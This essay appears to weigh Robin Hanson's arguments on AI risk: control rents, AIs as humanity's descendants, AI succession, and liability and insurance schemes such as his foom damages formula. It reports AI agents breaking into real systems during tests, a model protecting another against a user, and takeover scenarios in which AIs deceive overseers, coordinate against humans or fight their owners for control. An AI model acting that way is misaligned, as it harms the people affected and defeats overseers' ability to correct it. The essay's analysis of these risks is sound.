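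Yudkowsky also doubted that emulations would put up with serving much slower humans. Hanson asked whether he really couldn't imagine great inequality without the many poor immediately killing the few rich. Shulman answered that most genocides of the past hundred years had involved the robbery and murder of an unusually prosperous minority. He added that nobody would have to kill anyone, because if a society of emulations divided its income equally, each share could be enough to keep an emulation running but far too small to feed a human.

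Hanson thought this reasoning treated war as the normal case, when wars are rare and becoming rarer. He saw emulation as one more technology that displaces competitors by lowering costs. Shulman thought peace was possible, but he expected states with no material interest in it to be less peaceful, and he wanted treaties backed by inspections. The decline of war is weak evidence against his view, because it happened while nearly every government depended on the work of ordinary people.

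Hanson's comparison with retirees has a similar weakness. Workers who respect pensioners' savings expect to grow old themselves, but no AI expects to become human. An AI might, however, expect newer models to make it obsolete, and AXRP's interview with Assadi discusses AIs that retire. Like the retired ems in Hanson's book, such an AI would want the savings of the unproductive to be safe.

In "Are AIs Homo Economicus?", another of the 2008 essays, Hanson wrote that economists already understand how entirely selfish agents can cooperate, and that such agents would need only somewhat more policing than people do. He suspected that Yudkowsky feared even a distributed takeoff because he doubted that selfish agents could cooperate. Yudkowsky replied that he feared the opposite, that AIs would have no trouble coordinating to cut humans out of their legal systems, since an AI could monitor all its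 investments at once and inspect the source code of its advisers.

Hanson had suggested in the same essay that AIs might let others look inside their minds to prove they would keep a promise. This would make both trade and conspiracy safer. Grace's first deterrent works because plotters can't be sure they can trust one another. AIs that could read each other's intentions, or that were copies of one model, would have much less to fear from informers.

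### What AI agents could take from their owners

Hanson's other argument concerns AIs that work for people. A control rent is what an agent, such as a manager, gains at the expense of those it is meant to serve because they can't fully control it. In the 2023 restatement that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* answers, Hanson wrote that large organisations are already "super-intelligences" compared with individual people. Their leaders take control rents from owners, suppliers and customers, he argued, but competition keeps these rents tolerable.

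AIs would be faster than human managers and might be much stranger, so Hanson allowed for control rents two or four times as high as today's. He also expected an occasional venture to suffer the equivalent of a coup. He thought humans as a whole would still have a rich and growing future, as long as each venture was a small part of the world.

The argument depends on how large today's rents are, and he gave no figure for them. If agents now take 5% of what they manage, a fourfold increase would raise their share to 20%, and owners would keep 80% instead of 95%. An economy that doubled every few months would soon make up for that loss. But if agents now take 25%, a fourfold increase would leave owners with nothing.

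*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that experience with groups of humans tells us little about controlling an AI much smarter than the smartest person. Hanson replied in the comments that one AI becomes that dominant only after a foom, so its superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. This is a good answer to someone who assumes a local takeoff, but it doesn't help much if AIs improve together until all of them are far beyond human understanding.

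Christiano described a slower failure of this kind in 2019. In his account, AIs become very good at goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or few complaints, some of them learn to seek influence for its own sake, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society. Hanson answered in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that economists have studied agents for decades and found many things that make them harder to control, including hidden information, noisy results and easy coordination between agents, but haven't found that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. He suspected that a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, would do better with more capable people managing the child's fortune or kingdom.

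In *And the AI would have got away with it too*, Stuart Armstrong took the example literally. England's Edward V was twelve when his protector, the future Richard III, deposed him. The ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. A reader pointed out that advisers depose adult rulers too, so these cases matter only if children lose their thrones more often than adults do. Armstrong's broader point, which doesn't depend on that comparison, is that economists mostly study agents whom strong institutions can punish, whereas kings' protectors often escaped punishment.

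In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) reported that an extensive search turned up only two papers in which the employer was less rational than the agent. Most models in this literature also assume that courts enforce contracts and that the employer knows every action the agent could take. Christiano told them that his scenario didn't need unusually high rents. AIs could save ordinary rents until they had more influence than people, and the damage would come from how they used that influence. A model of agency rents leaves out such damage, just as it would leave out the harm if an agent spent her earnings on a gun and shot her employer.

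Hanson replied that he had only put the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different, and that critics can accuse any theory of making unrealistic assumptions. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) supports his choice of theory by arguing that economists already have the concepts to describe AI agents with secret goals. But two papers are far too few to show that a large gap in intelligence is harmless.

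### How long it takes to notice misbehaviour

Hanson expected ordinary testing to reveal misaligned AI during a transition of about ten years. Readers of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* doubted that software testing was that good. One cited Heartbleed, a flaw in an encryption library used across much of the internet, which went unnoticed for about two years. Another flaw, Log4Shell, lasted about seven years. Hanson answered that firms track their revenue closely and would investigate if unhappy customers began to leave. A critic replied that an AI planning a takeover wouldn't reduce revenue before it succeeded.

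In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, which is some evidence about less ambitious misbehaviour. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the tests were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes a wider search of the company's records and reports that all four incidents came from one partner's tests. The models ran without the safeguards that released products have.

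OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). That month it also began publishing incidents under a new disclosure framework, starting with six (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It published four more in October and rated two of those four "critical", yet it had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

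Outsiders found some of the incidents first. Reuters revealed one that OpenAI hadn't disclosed (MacDonald 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Researchers found others and suggested that the agents might still have been active in September (Nolan 2026, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*).

Hanson's side can point out that people discovered these failures and that no AI used them to take over anything. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* found that its models had kept to the exercises they were given and sometimes tried to stop. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which didn't try to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done. Hanson thought developers should wait for concrete problems like these and then fix them.

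Yudkowsky's side can point to the delay, and to the fact that Anthropic's incidents happened during testing meant to make the models safe. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive action. Agents that hid their actions would presumably take longer to catch. Anthropic's other case studies of misaligned agents include models that protected another model against a user's instructions, so the lack of coordination in the security incidents may not be typical.

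A three-month delay in noticing a problem is hard for Hanson to dismiss. He told Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, that people can control an AI as they would a new housekeeper, by correcting its mistakes until it understands what they want. That works only if they see the mistakes in time. Three months is short compared with a ten-year transition, but an economy that doubled every month would grow eightfold in that time. AI monitors could work much faster than people, but they would help only if their owners could trust them.

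### Independent AIs and working courts

Hanson also told Hanania that if there were a million similarly capable AIs, the others would limit what any one of them could do. The number of separate designs matters more here than the number of copies. Suppose people own a thousand equal ventures, each with a 1% chance of a coup each year. If the risks are independent, people should expect to lose about ten a year and will almost never lose a hundred. If all thousand run on one model that fails everywhere or nowhere, they have a 1% chance each year of losing them all. A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* noted that three to five products dominate most kinds of basic software, and thought one AI would probably take at least 40% of the market.

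Having many different AIs wouldn't be enough to keep people safe without working courts. An owner can limit an agent's control rents only if the owner can dismiss it, sue it or switch it off. To keep up with AI offenders, police and courts would probably need their own AIs, and somebody would have to make sure those AIs upheld the law. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin 2026) proposes a "law-first" approach to making AIs behave as people want. A reader of *Prefer Law to Values* had already pointed out that such an approach makes Hanson's two options, law and values, hard to separate, because anyone who can build robots to value obeying the law could give them other good values too.

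Even law-abiding AIs could take human property if they were able to change the law. Hanson recognised this danger with immigrants to a democracy, who might vote to overturn the laws under which existing residents prosper. He suggested that people might prefer robots that vote like most other voters, which is a preference about the robots' values.

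## The argument that AIs are our descendants

Even if the law kept people safe, AIs might still run the world by values people wouldn't have chosen. Hanson thinks this should bother people much less than it does. He argues that AIs will be our descendants, and that every generation leaves the world to descendants who differ from it.

### From Moravec to Hanson

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, popularised the comparison in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He argued that people inherit culture as well as genes, that culture now changes far faster, and that it could carry on without human genes once machines could maintain and improve themselves. Moravec welcomed this. He expected the machines to work for people for a while and then, like grown children, to make their own way while their human parents faded away.

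Hanson put a related view to Yudkowsky in "Two Visions of Heritage", a December 2008 essay that the two later reprinted. He described humanity's inheritance as a huge stock of innovations in cells, minds and economic habits. Competition had built up this stock, which contained values as well as beliefs. Newer layers replace older ones, as farming replaced hunting. Ems would drop the human body but keep the mind, and later AIs might carry the contents of human minds in new architectures, while values would keep changing.

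Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson would regard any change in values as a disaster. He argued that if hardly anyone in the future shares your values, you should expect the future to contain little that you value. Unless Hanson could name something good that would survive anyway, Yudkowsky said, people should take almost any risk to prevent such a future. Hanson replied that ems might be only mildly upset at dying while recent copies of them lived on, and that he could accept this change, but he didn't name a change he would reject.

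Hanson returned to the subject in a short response to two AI safety researchers in a 2013 anthology, where he treated strict control of AI's values as an extreme measure in a conflict between generations. In 2023, he wrote two essays for the online magazine Quillette. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he accused people who fear AI of "othering" it, or marking it out for suspicion, exclusion or domination. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he borrowed Moravec's phrase and called future AIs "literally our descendants".

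The second essay compares the fear of AI to a hypothetical argument that nobody should be allowed to leave Earth. According to that argument, space is so much bigger than Earth that its settlers would eventually dominate, and they might kill everyone at home. Hanson thought this reasoning was mistaken because no space people exist yet, and any future ones will be descendants of people on Earth.

### The argument in steps

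Hanson's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AIs will inherit much of their minds from human culture, so they will be our descendants.
2. Even without AI, future humans would come to differ greatly from us.
3. We accept such change in our children and in later generations.
4. AIs are no likelier than those strange future humans to kill people, steal from them or create a worthless world.
5. A special fear of AIs is therefore partiality towards our own kind.

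The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructed the argument in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* (2024). In his reconstruction, people fear AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to murder and seize property, and more likely to have values that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson rejects both expectations and concludes that the extra fear is arbitrary. This version of the argument depends almost entirely on a factual claim about how AIs will behave.

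Hanson also makes the evolutionary claim that natural selection favours creatures that indulge their descendants, however strange, and the moral claim that we have no good reason to treat AIs worse than other descendants. One claim could be true without the other, since natural selection could favour something immoral, and AIs could be harmless without being anyone's descendants.

### Whether AIs are likelier to kill or steal

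In the first Quillette essay, Hanson gave two main reasons to expect AIs to behave about as well as people. He argued that firms will design AIs to fill jobs made for humans, so AIs will think and act roughly like humans. He also argued that most people obey the law because they fear punishment and disapproval, and these could restrain AIs too.

Carlsmith found this under-argued. He argued that training an AI to fit into the human economy may not give it human values, and that the law may not restrain AIs once they hold most of the hard power. He also denied that fear of something different is always prejudice. If Bob differs from you in that he likes to murder, you have good reason to worry about him gaining power. Carlsmith added that the people most worried about AI, including Yudkowsky, generally care about the welfare of any AI that can feel, and don't mind that it is made of silicon.

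A reader of Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson on another point, arguing that AIs might have no more reason to unite against humans than clever people have to unite against everyone else. Clever people could in principle band together and win, the reader said, but they don't because they don't think of themselves as one group. Another reader replied that this assumes many AIs are already reliably on our side, and that otherwise the result might look much the same to us as if the AIs had united.

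Natural selection gives another reason to doubt Hanson's factual claim. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will probably give the most successful AIs undesirable traits, such as selfishness. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in *The Selfish Machine* that AIs are more like dogs than wild animals. Breeders select against aggression, and people still decide which AIs to develop and release. But Boudry counts an animal as domesticated only while humans control its reproduction, so his argument weakens as AIs take over more of the design of their successors.

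Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made a different case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Hanson summarises it, knowing how a mind was trained is little help in predicting what it will want in new conditions. For example, people evolved a taste for sugar and then invented artificial sweeteners. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objected that the same reasoning would count against any descendants changed by training or selection, including human ones. He argued that if nobody can predict what a large and powerful future group will want, we would have to prevent every such group from existing.

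Some people told Hanson that AI was different because it would change faster and its desires were easier to reshape. He answered that human culture already makes people quite pliable, and that he saw no reason to care how fast change happens in clock time. But clock time matters to people alive now, because most of us will live to see values become alien if that takes ten years, but not if it takes a thousand.

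Pliability is harder to settle. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* argued that raising children works only because the structure of the human brain limits what a child can become, and that an AI has no such limits. Another replied that language models already imitate people fairly well, although the evidence that they resemble us in other ways is mixed.

Hanson also doubted that training tells us nothing about later desires. One reader of his reply, Falk Lieder, thought that a taste for ice cream was predictable, because any creature with limited brainpower will have rough detectors for useful things such as food, and new products can set them off. Another reader, Erich Grunewald, countered with poetry, chess and monasteries, which he thought nobody could have predicted from the pressures that shaped early humans.

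Grunewald granted that Lieder's approach might show that such surprises are likely, even if it can't predict which ones will occur. That leaves a good deal of uncertainty about what AIs will want, which is not enough to support Hanson's argument, because the argument requires AIs to be no more dangerous than future humans.

### Whether natural selection favours AI descendants

Hanson's evolutionary claim depends on an unusual definition of "genes". In the second Quillette essay, he defined a person's genes as whatever parts of them shape their behaviour and that of their descendants. He argued that most human genes in this sense have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. In his view, people are now passing on laughter, friendship, music, markets and law to AIs, so AIs will carry human genes. He concluded that anyone who instinctively wants to fight them is making a "huge evolutionary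 mistake".

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) replies that Hanson confuses several lines of inheritance. A human being carries DNA, culture and gut bacteria, each with its own generations. AIs may inherit the culture but none of the DNA. If AIs replaced people, human DNA would die out, so people who resist are defending one lineage against another, which is not a mistake. Reed warblers face a similar problem with cuckoos. A cuckoo chick carries none of the warbler's genes, so natural selection has favoured warblers that throw cuckoo eggs out of the nest.

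The same post argues that culture and DNA already compete, because time and money spent on learning and spreading ideas can't go towards raising children. Hanson himself cites falling birth rates as the clearest proof that culture can be bad for people biologically, and this example shows that what helps a culture spread may not help the people who carry it.

Hanson defended his definition of a descendant in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, he wrote, a descendant is any later thing that resembles an earlier thing, and shares its tendency to make more such things, because the earlier thing caused it to. DNA is only one way for this to happen. He accepted that this makes a novel a descendant of its author, and that even pebbles knocked along by a kicked pebble count as its descendants. But he argued that some descendants deserve more indulgence than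 others, and that the best candidates inherit more from us, need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely. He thought advanced AIs would do well by these standards.

One reader answered that stretching the word "descendants" to cover AIs gives nobody a reason to care about them. Instinct and tradition lead people to care about biological children. Hanson had allowed for something like this in *On Evolved Values*, where he wrote that evolved creatures act as if they valued having many descendants, at least in the environments that shaped them. The environments that shaped humans did not include a choice between children and AIs.

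Hanson's comparison with space settlement has a similar gap. He granted that some hostility to settlement might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be poorly suited to space. No one's biological children will be AIs, so the same exception seems to cover hostility to AI from anyone who cares about their biological family.

### Whether we should welcome strange successors

Hanson bases his moral claim partly on history. Human values have changed enormously, and people today are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make their own values permanent. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. If we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would also be glad that we had created them.

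Carlsmith prefers to ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after thinking it over. One traditional answer is that they would. Aristotle defended slavery, for example, but perhaps someone could have convinced him it was wrong. Hanson can't easily give this answer, because he thinks competition and chance change values much more than good arguments do. On his account, we might horrify the Greeks even after they reflected carefully, and our descendants might likewise horrify us. Carlsmith points out that this looks like a reason to control the future more, including the values of future humans. So the premise that humans will change greatly can count against Hanson's conclusion.

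Carlsmith still shares some of Hanson's unease about such control, but he rejects the idea that choosing what kind of mind to create amounts to brainwashing. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips, and you divert it to a button that will create Bill, who has decent values. You haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith admits that training an existing AI raises more serious worries.

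According to a commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, Hanson fears that a civilisation determined to prevent its values from changing would become so restrained that it might not settle other stars in the next billion years. The commenter suggested a delay instead, arguing that it would be worth taking more than ten years out of a billion to work out which changes would be good.

The argument assumes that AIs would have lives worth caring about. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Alexander contrasts two futures. In one, AIs resemble friendly film robots, with their own hopes, politics and art. In the other, an AI that isn't conscious kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He expects something in between. He would want successors to be conscious, separate individuals who care about things like art and philosophy, and he doubts that competition guarantees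 any of these traits.

If AIs feel nothing and value nothing worthwhile, the comparison with children fails. Parents can accept that their children will live differently because the children will still experience their lives. If unconscious machines replaced people, they could inherit every book and song but would not enjoy any of them.

Hanson wrote in the first Quillette essay that he wouldn't speculate about when AIs might become conscious, since it made little difference to his analysis. That is reasonable for his economics, but his moral claim depends on whether AIs are conscious. In 2025 he said that joy and happiness seemed likely to be common among minds, which is more an impression than an argument. He also isn't easily alarmed by the prospect of AIs with narrow values. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* describes an exchange in which Katja Grace worried that AIs might want only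 profit, and Hanson replied that people already want profit. That doesn't address her worry, because people also want many other things.

### A descendant who kills its parents

Suppose a couple raise a son who has their genes, their language and most of their tastes, and he kills them to get their house. This case challenges the premise that we accept change in our children. Parents may accept that a son will change his religion or move abroad, but they don't accept his killing them, and they aren't showing prejudice against the young if they defend themselves. The case doesn't challenge the premise about inheritance, because the son is their descendant by anyone's definition, or the premise that future humans will differ from us.

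We can't use natural selection to judge whether descendants may kill their parents. In some spider species, the young eat their mother, and selection has favoured mothers who let them because well-fed young leave more offspring. Few human parents would think they should do the same. Hanson's standard for judging descendants counts harm to other descendants, so it would count against a child who murdered his siblings but not one who murdered his parents. It would, however, count heavily against an AI that killed everyone, because the dead would include our human children.

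Hanson can answer that one murderous son is no reason to fear children in general, and that what matters is how often children turn murderous. In Quillette he observed that working adults could kill all the retirees for their savings, but that law and self-interest stop them. He also warned that enslaved AIs might revolt. He thought freeing them would cost little because, like ems, they would earn close to subsistence anyway.

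How often people have murdered in the past may be a poor guide to how AIs will behave. A reply in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion Evidence* notes that people have often had different values from their ancestors, but have rarely had both the power and the desire to exterminate them. Another reply there says that we could also call a computer virus or a nuclear weapon design our "child", but nobody would treat it like one.

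In Alexander's test case, which involves no family tie, an alien fleet is coming to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams. He would still fight them, and doubts that this is prejudice any more than it was racist for Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't want to replace us by force. Most people would judge the aliens and the son alike, though only the son is a descendant, which suggests that descent matters much less than violence.

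If Hanson drops the premise that we accept change in our children, he can only ask people to be consistent. If AIs are no more likely than future humans to kill people or ruin the world, nobody should fear AIs more. But this no longer shows how much anyone should fear either, and a person could be consistent by becoming more afraid of future humans.

Hanson could instead limit the premise to peaceful change, which many more people would accept. His conclusion would then follow only if AIs turned out to be peaceful and their lives worthwhile. His opponents deny this, and calling AIs our descendants doesn't help to settle the disagreement.

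### The debate on AI succession

Some people now argue that AI should replace humanity. In 2015 Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for preferring humans to future digital minds. In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. In his words, it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

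Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium that Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised in New York in September 2025 on a "worthy successor" to humanity. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that may not be the best one to carry it. A researcher at a major AI company told the reporter that he didn't mind if humans died out, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. His argument relied almost entirely on Hanson's premise about inheritance.

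Others hope to become the successors themselves. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told his guests that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically. His reason was that people could now upload their minds, although no one can do this yet.

Hanson is more moderate than many successionists, since he expects humans to keep their property and live well. But he has become more worried about changing values. In an interview with Faggella for The Trajectory, he argued that any successor must be adaptive, and warned that humanity is losing the abilities that once made civilisations robust. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* summarises his reasons. The world has far fewer distinct cultures than it once had, activism and competition for status change them quickly, and cultures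 that work badly seldom die out. Hanson predicts that the population will fall and innovation will end in roughly 50 to 100 years, and that the descendants of insular groups with high birth rates will then rise.

Hanson has therefore named a change in values that he regards as a disaster, as Yudkowsky asked him to do in 2008. But he judges a culture largely by whether it can last, and an AI that killed its makers might easily last.

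Critics of succession disagree about how much of humanity to preserve. Erik Hoel argued in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* that people who plan for the long term neglect the goal of keeping humanity human. Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* also called on people to "remain profoundly human". Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, found this insufficient because humans have always changed and always will. She wanted a new humanism for deciding which changes to embrace. She argued against the successionists that nothing is valuable from a cosmic point of view, only to someone, and that human beings are valuable to themselves.

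Hanson expects AIs to pass on human traits to the AIs they build. The computer scientist David Duvenaud raised a problem for this premise in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He argued that culture has so far helped people to flourish, but that machines may increasingly pass ideas to one another, and their culture could then drift in directions that are bad for humans. Even if each generation of AIs kept 95% of what it inherited from us, only about 36% would remain after twenty generations, and developers already release new models every few months.

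## Liability and insurance in place of regulation

Hanson opposes preemptive rules that would slow AI, but he has proposed making its owners pay heavily when it causes certain kinds of harm. Holding owners liable doesn't require anyone to know beforehand how to make AI safe.

### Why Hanson resists slowing AI by rule

In his 2023 restatement, Hanson pointed to nuclear power as a warning. He wrote that regulations inspired by nightmare scenarios had kept it from reaching most of its potential for seventy years, and that vague fears had mostly stopped many other promising technologies rather than just slowing them. People who want to slow AI often argue that even a tiny chance of extinction justifies a delay. Hanson thought they were assuming the same progress would still come later. If a pause became permanent, the loss would be far greater than they expect.

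He also doubted that people can learn much about controlling a technology before it exists. He wrote that nobody in 1500 could have done much to work out how to control twentieth-century organisations and weapons. He told AI Impacts that people who save their resources have more to work with later, and that they should usually wait until a problem appears in a substantial form, though he allowed for exceptions.

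Waiting makes sense only if people can recover from the first serious failure, and Yudkowsky denies that they can. Hanson's own test has also started to favour action. In 2023 he argued that there was little to study because chatbots were nothing like the self-improving agents people feared. Developers now report agents that break into real systems, so researchers have working examples to study.

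### The formula for damages

In *Foom Liability* (Hanson, 2023), Hanson looked for a policy that would help a lot if the risk of foom is high and impose little burden if it is low. He started with strict liability, a duty to pay for harm even if one was careful. Drivers usually owe damages only if they drove carelessly, but people who use dynamite or keep pet tigers owe them regardless, because it is hard to judge how much care is enough. Hanson thought it was also hard to judge this for AI that might foom. Anyone who might owe more than they own would have to buy insurance.

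If an AI caused certain kinds of harm, its owner would then pay

D = (M + H) × F^N

Here D is the total damages, H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed sum above zero, and F is a multiplier above one. N is how many of these eight danger signs contributed to the harm:

- The AI was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
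- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values had changed greatly.
- It fought its owner for control of itself.
- It stole property from someone other than its owner.

Most of the signs come from Hanson's list of what a foom would need. The table shows the damages for three possible values of F, assuming the harm is $10 million and M is $1 million.

| Danger signs | F = 1.5 | F = 2 | F = 3 |
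|---|---|---|---|
| None | $11 million | $11 million | $11 million |
| Three | $37 million | $88 million | $297 million |
| Five | $84 million | $352 million | $2.7 billion |
| All eight | $282 million | $2.8 billion | $72 billion |

Hanson didn't propose values for M and F. He hoped that people who disagreed about the danger could accept the formula and argue only about the numbers.

M matters most when an AI does little damage before somebody stops it. If F is 2 and an AI shows all eight signs but causes only $10,000 of harm, its owner would owe $259 million with M and $2.6 million without it. Some harm is still necessary. When asked what would count as a near miss, Hanson said that the person responsible must have had a duty to avoid the harm, an AI must have been involved, and at least one of the eight signs must have been present. The first row of the table is therefore only a baseline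 for comparison.

In 2024 Hanson added that most of the money should go to a much broader group than the victims, because otherwise people might profit from being harmed.

### Why near misses are supposed to deter a catastrophe

No one can sue after extinction, so the liability rule has to work through smaller accidents. Hanson thought there were probably many near misses for every extreme scenario. An AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners' control without being capable enough to do much damage. An owner who works to prevent these accidents should also make the worst case less likely.

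For example, suppose a project has five danger signs and a 5% chance of an accident that does $10 million of harm, and that $5 million of better monitoring would halve that chance. If the owner has to pay only for the harm, the monitoring saves $250,000 on average and isn't worth buying. With F at 2, it saves $8.8 million on average. If the monitoring also halves the chance of a catastrophe, it protects everyone else too.

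But if near misses are fifty times rarer, the saving falls to $176,000 and the owner doesn't buy the monitoring. Near misses might be rare if AI improves very suddenly, or if a capable AI waits until it is sure to win. The monitoring might also prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For instance, an owner who trains an AI out of clumsy deception could make it better at deceiving people.

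Owners may also hide near misses. Hanson justified the extra damages partly by the chance that a harm would go unpunished, but larger damages also give an owner more reason to conceal the harm. US officials have faced a similar problem. Eastland (2026) reports in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* that Trump's AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage companies to disclose more.

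The list of signs is also out of date. Leading models now act as agents and do a wide range of tasks, so even an ordinary accident involving one could easily show two of the signs. With F at 2, that would quadruple the damages. A court would also have to decide whether an AI that writes much of its developer's code is "self-improving".

Yudkowsky said he could see the proposal "actually helping" if it were enforced worldwide. That condition would be hard to meet because a country could attract developers by refusing to enforce the rule, and anyone can download an open-weight model and run it somewhere with weak courts.

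### McCluskey's insurance requirement

Peter McCluskey, who had reviewed *The Age of Em*, at first thought foom liability would amount to an almost total ban on human-level AI, but on reflection he preferred it to any likely pause or ban. He wanted the most ambitious developers worldwide to carry insurance against roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damages. He argued that whoever had to pay would study the risks more carefully than politicians or industry committees would.

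McCluskey guessed that liability would supply only about a tenth of the ideal incentive, because the worst accidents would cost more than any company could pay. But he worried less about a developer that knowingly took a 5% chance of killing everyone than about an overconfident one. If the overconfident developer's insurer saw a 5% chance of a minor war, the premium might be high enough to stop the developer from going ahead.

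He also considered what the penalty should be for a near miss, such as an AI that hacks and blackmails its way into apparent control of several nuclear arsenals and is then shut down without clear harm to anyone innocent. He thought $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten, would be about right.

If countries could agree on such a system, McCluskey thought the most likely result (55%) was a leaky ban in which clever start-ups escaped the insurance requirement. He gave a 20% chance that it would have little effect and a 5% chance that it would become a permanent ban. Overall, he put the chance of an important safety benefit at 5%, which he considered a great deal given the danger.

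To illustrate the permanent ban, McCluskey cited small aircraft, where he thought liability had held back innovation much as regulation had held back nuclear power. The example is awkward for Hanson because foom liability could produce the same halt he fears from regulators if courts kept raising damages or insurers refused to sell coverage.

### Weil's case for punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, starts from the same gap in the law. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he explains that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes using punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation for the victim's loss, to charge for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it.

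In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil imagined a system that does limited harm but could have done far worse. The odds that it would kill a million people were 1 in 10,000, and the odds that it would wipe out humanity were 1 in 1,000,000. With eight billion people alive, those risks amount to 100 and 8,000 expected deaths. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure US regulators use, they come to $81 billion. If the limited harm had only a one in ten chance of happening, damages would have to be ten times higher for the developer to face the full expected cost in advance.

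Almost all of that $81 billion comes from the chance of extinction. If a jury put that chance at one in ten million, the total would be $9 billion. Weil accepts that juries would make large errors, but thinks the incentive would still work if their estimates weren't consistently too high or too low. He adds that regulators would need to know more than a jury, because they would have to know how to reduce the risk as well as estimate it.

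Weil finds Hanson's formula fairly arbitrary because it weights all eight signs equally and treats each as either present or absent, although an AI might be only partly self-improving. Hanson told Weil that he wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil doubts the formula would limit it much. Weil would instead raise damages when preventing the accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, which gives a developer less to gain from preventing only the harmless failures.

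Present US law would block much of either plan. Courts can award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits them relative to the victim's compensation. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be acceptable. In the example with F at 2, Hanson's formula passes that ratio at the fourth danger sign. Congress could enact a formula but couldn't remove the constitutional limit.

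The size of available policies also limits what insurance can cover. Weil understood that the largest policies paid about $10 billion, enough for roughly 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. He would let each developer show how much insurance it could buy, and use punitive damages to address the risk of harm beyond that amount. By early 2026 he was proposing insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College talk listing (2026).

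Other scholars see liability as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers put other people at risk. He doesn't oppose regulation, but he wants any new law to explicitly preserve victims' right to sue.

### Liability law and insurance in late 2026

The United States has no general federal law on who pays when an AI causes harm. Victims rely mainly on state law and usually have to prove carelessness or a defective product. Courts are starting to treat AI as a product. In Garcia v. Character.AI, a judge let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer go ahead (UIC Law Library, *AI as a Product*). California no longer lets defendants escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but they can still argue that they took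 ordinary care.

Several proposals would go further, though most still fall short of Hanson's. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to hold developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). When he announced it, Hawley said it would cover reckless design and deployment, so careful developers would owe nothing. At a Senate hearing reported in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability instead. He also warned that hacking laws can be hard to apply because they require proof of intent.

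The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers in federal court for defective design and failure to warn, and bring some strict liability claims, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) is closer to Hanson's proposal because it applies strict liability to the most powerful systems. But this liability applies only if a system causes a catastrophe, when the developer may be unable to pay, whereas Hanson's rule would make developers pay for much smaller accidents.

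Congress has passed none of these. Democrats won both chambers in November and may clarify liability after they take control in January, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

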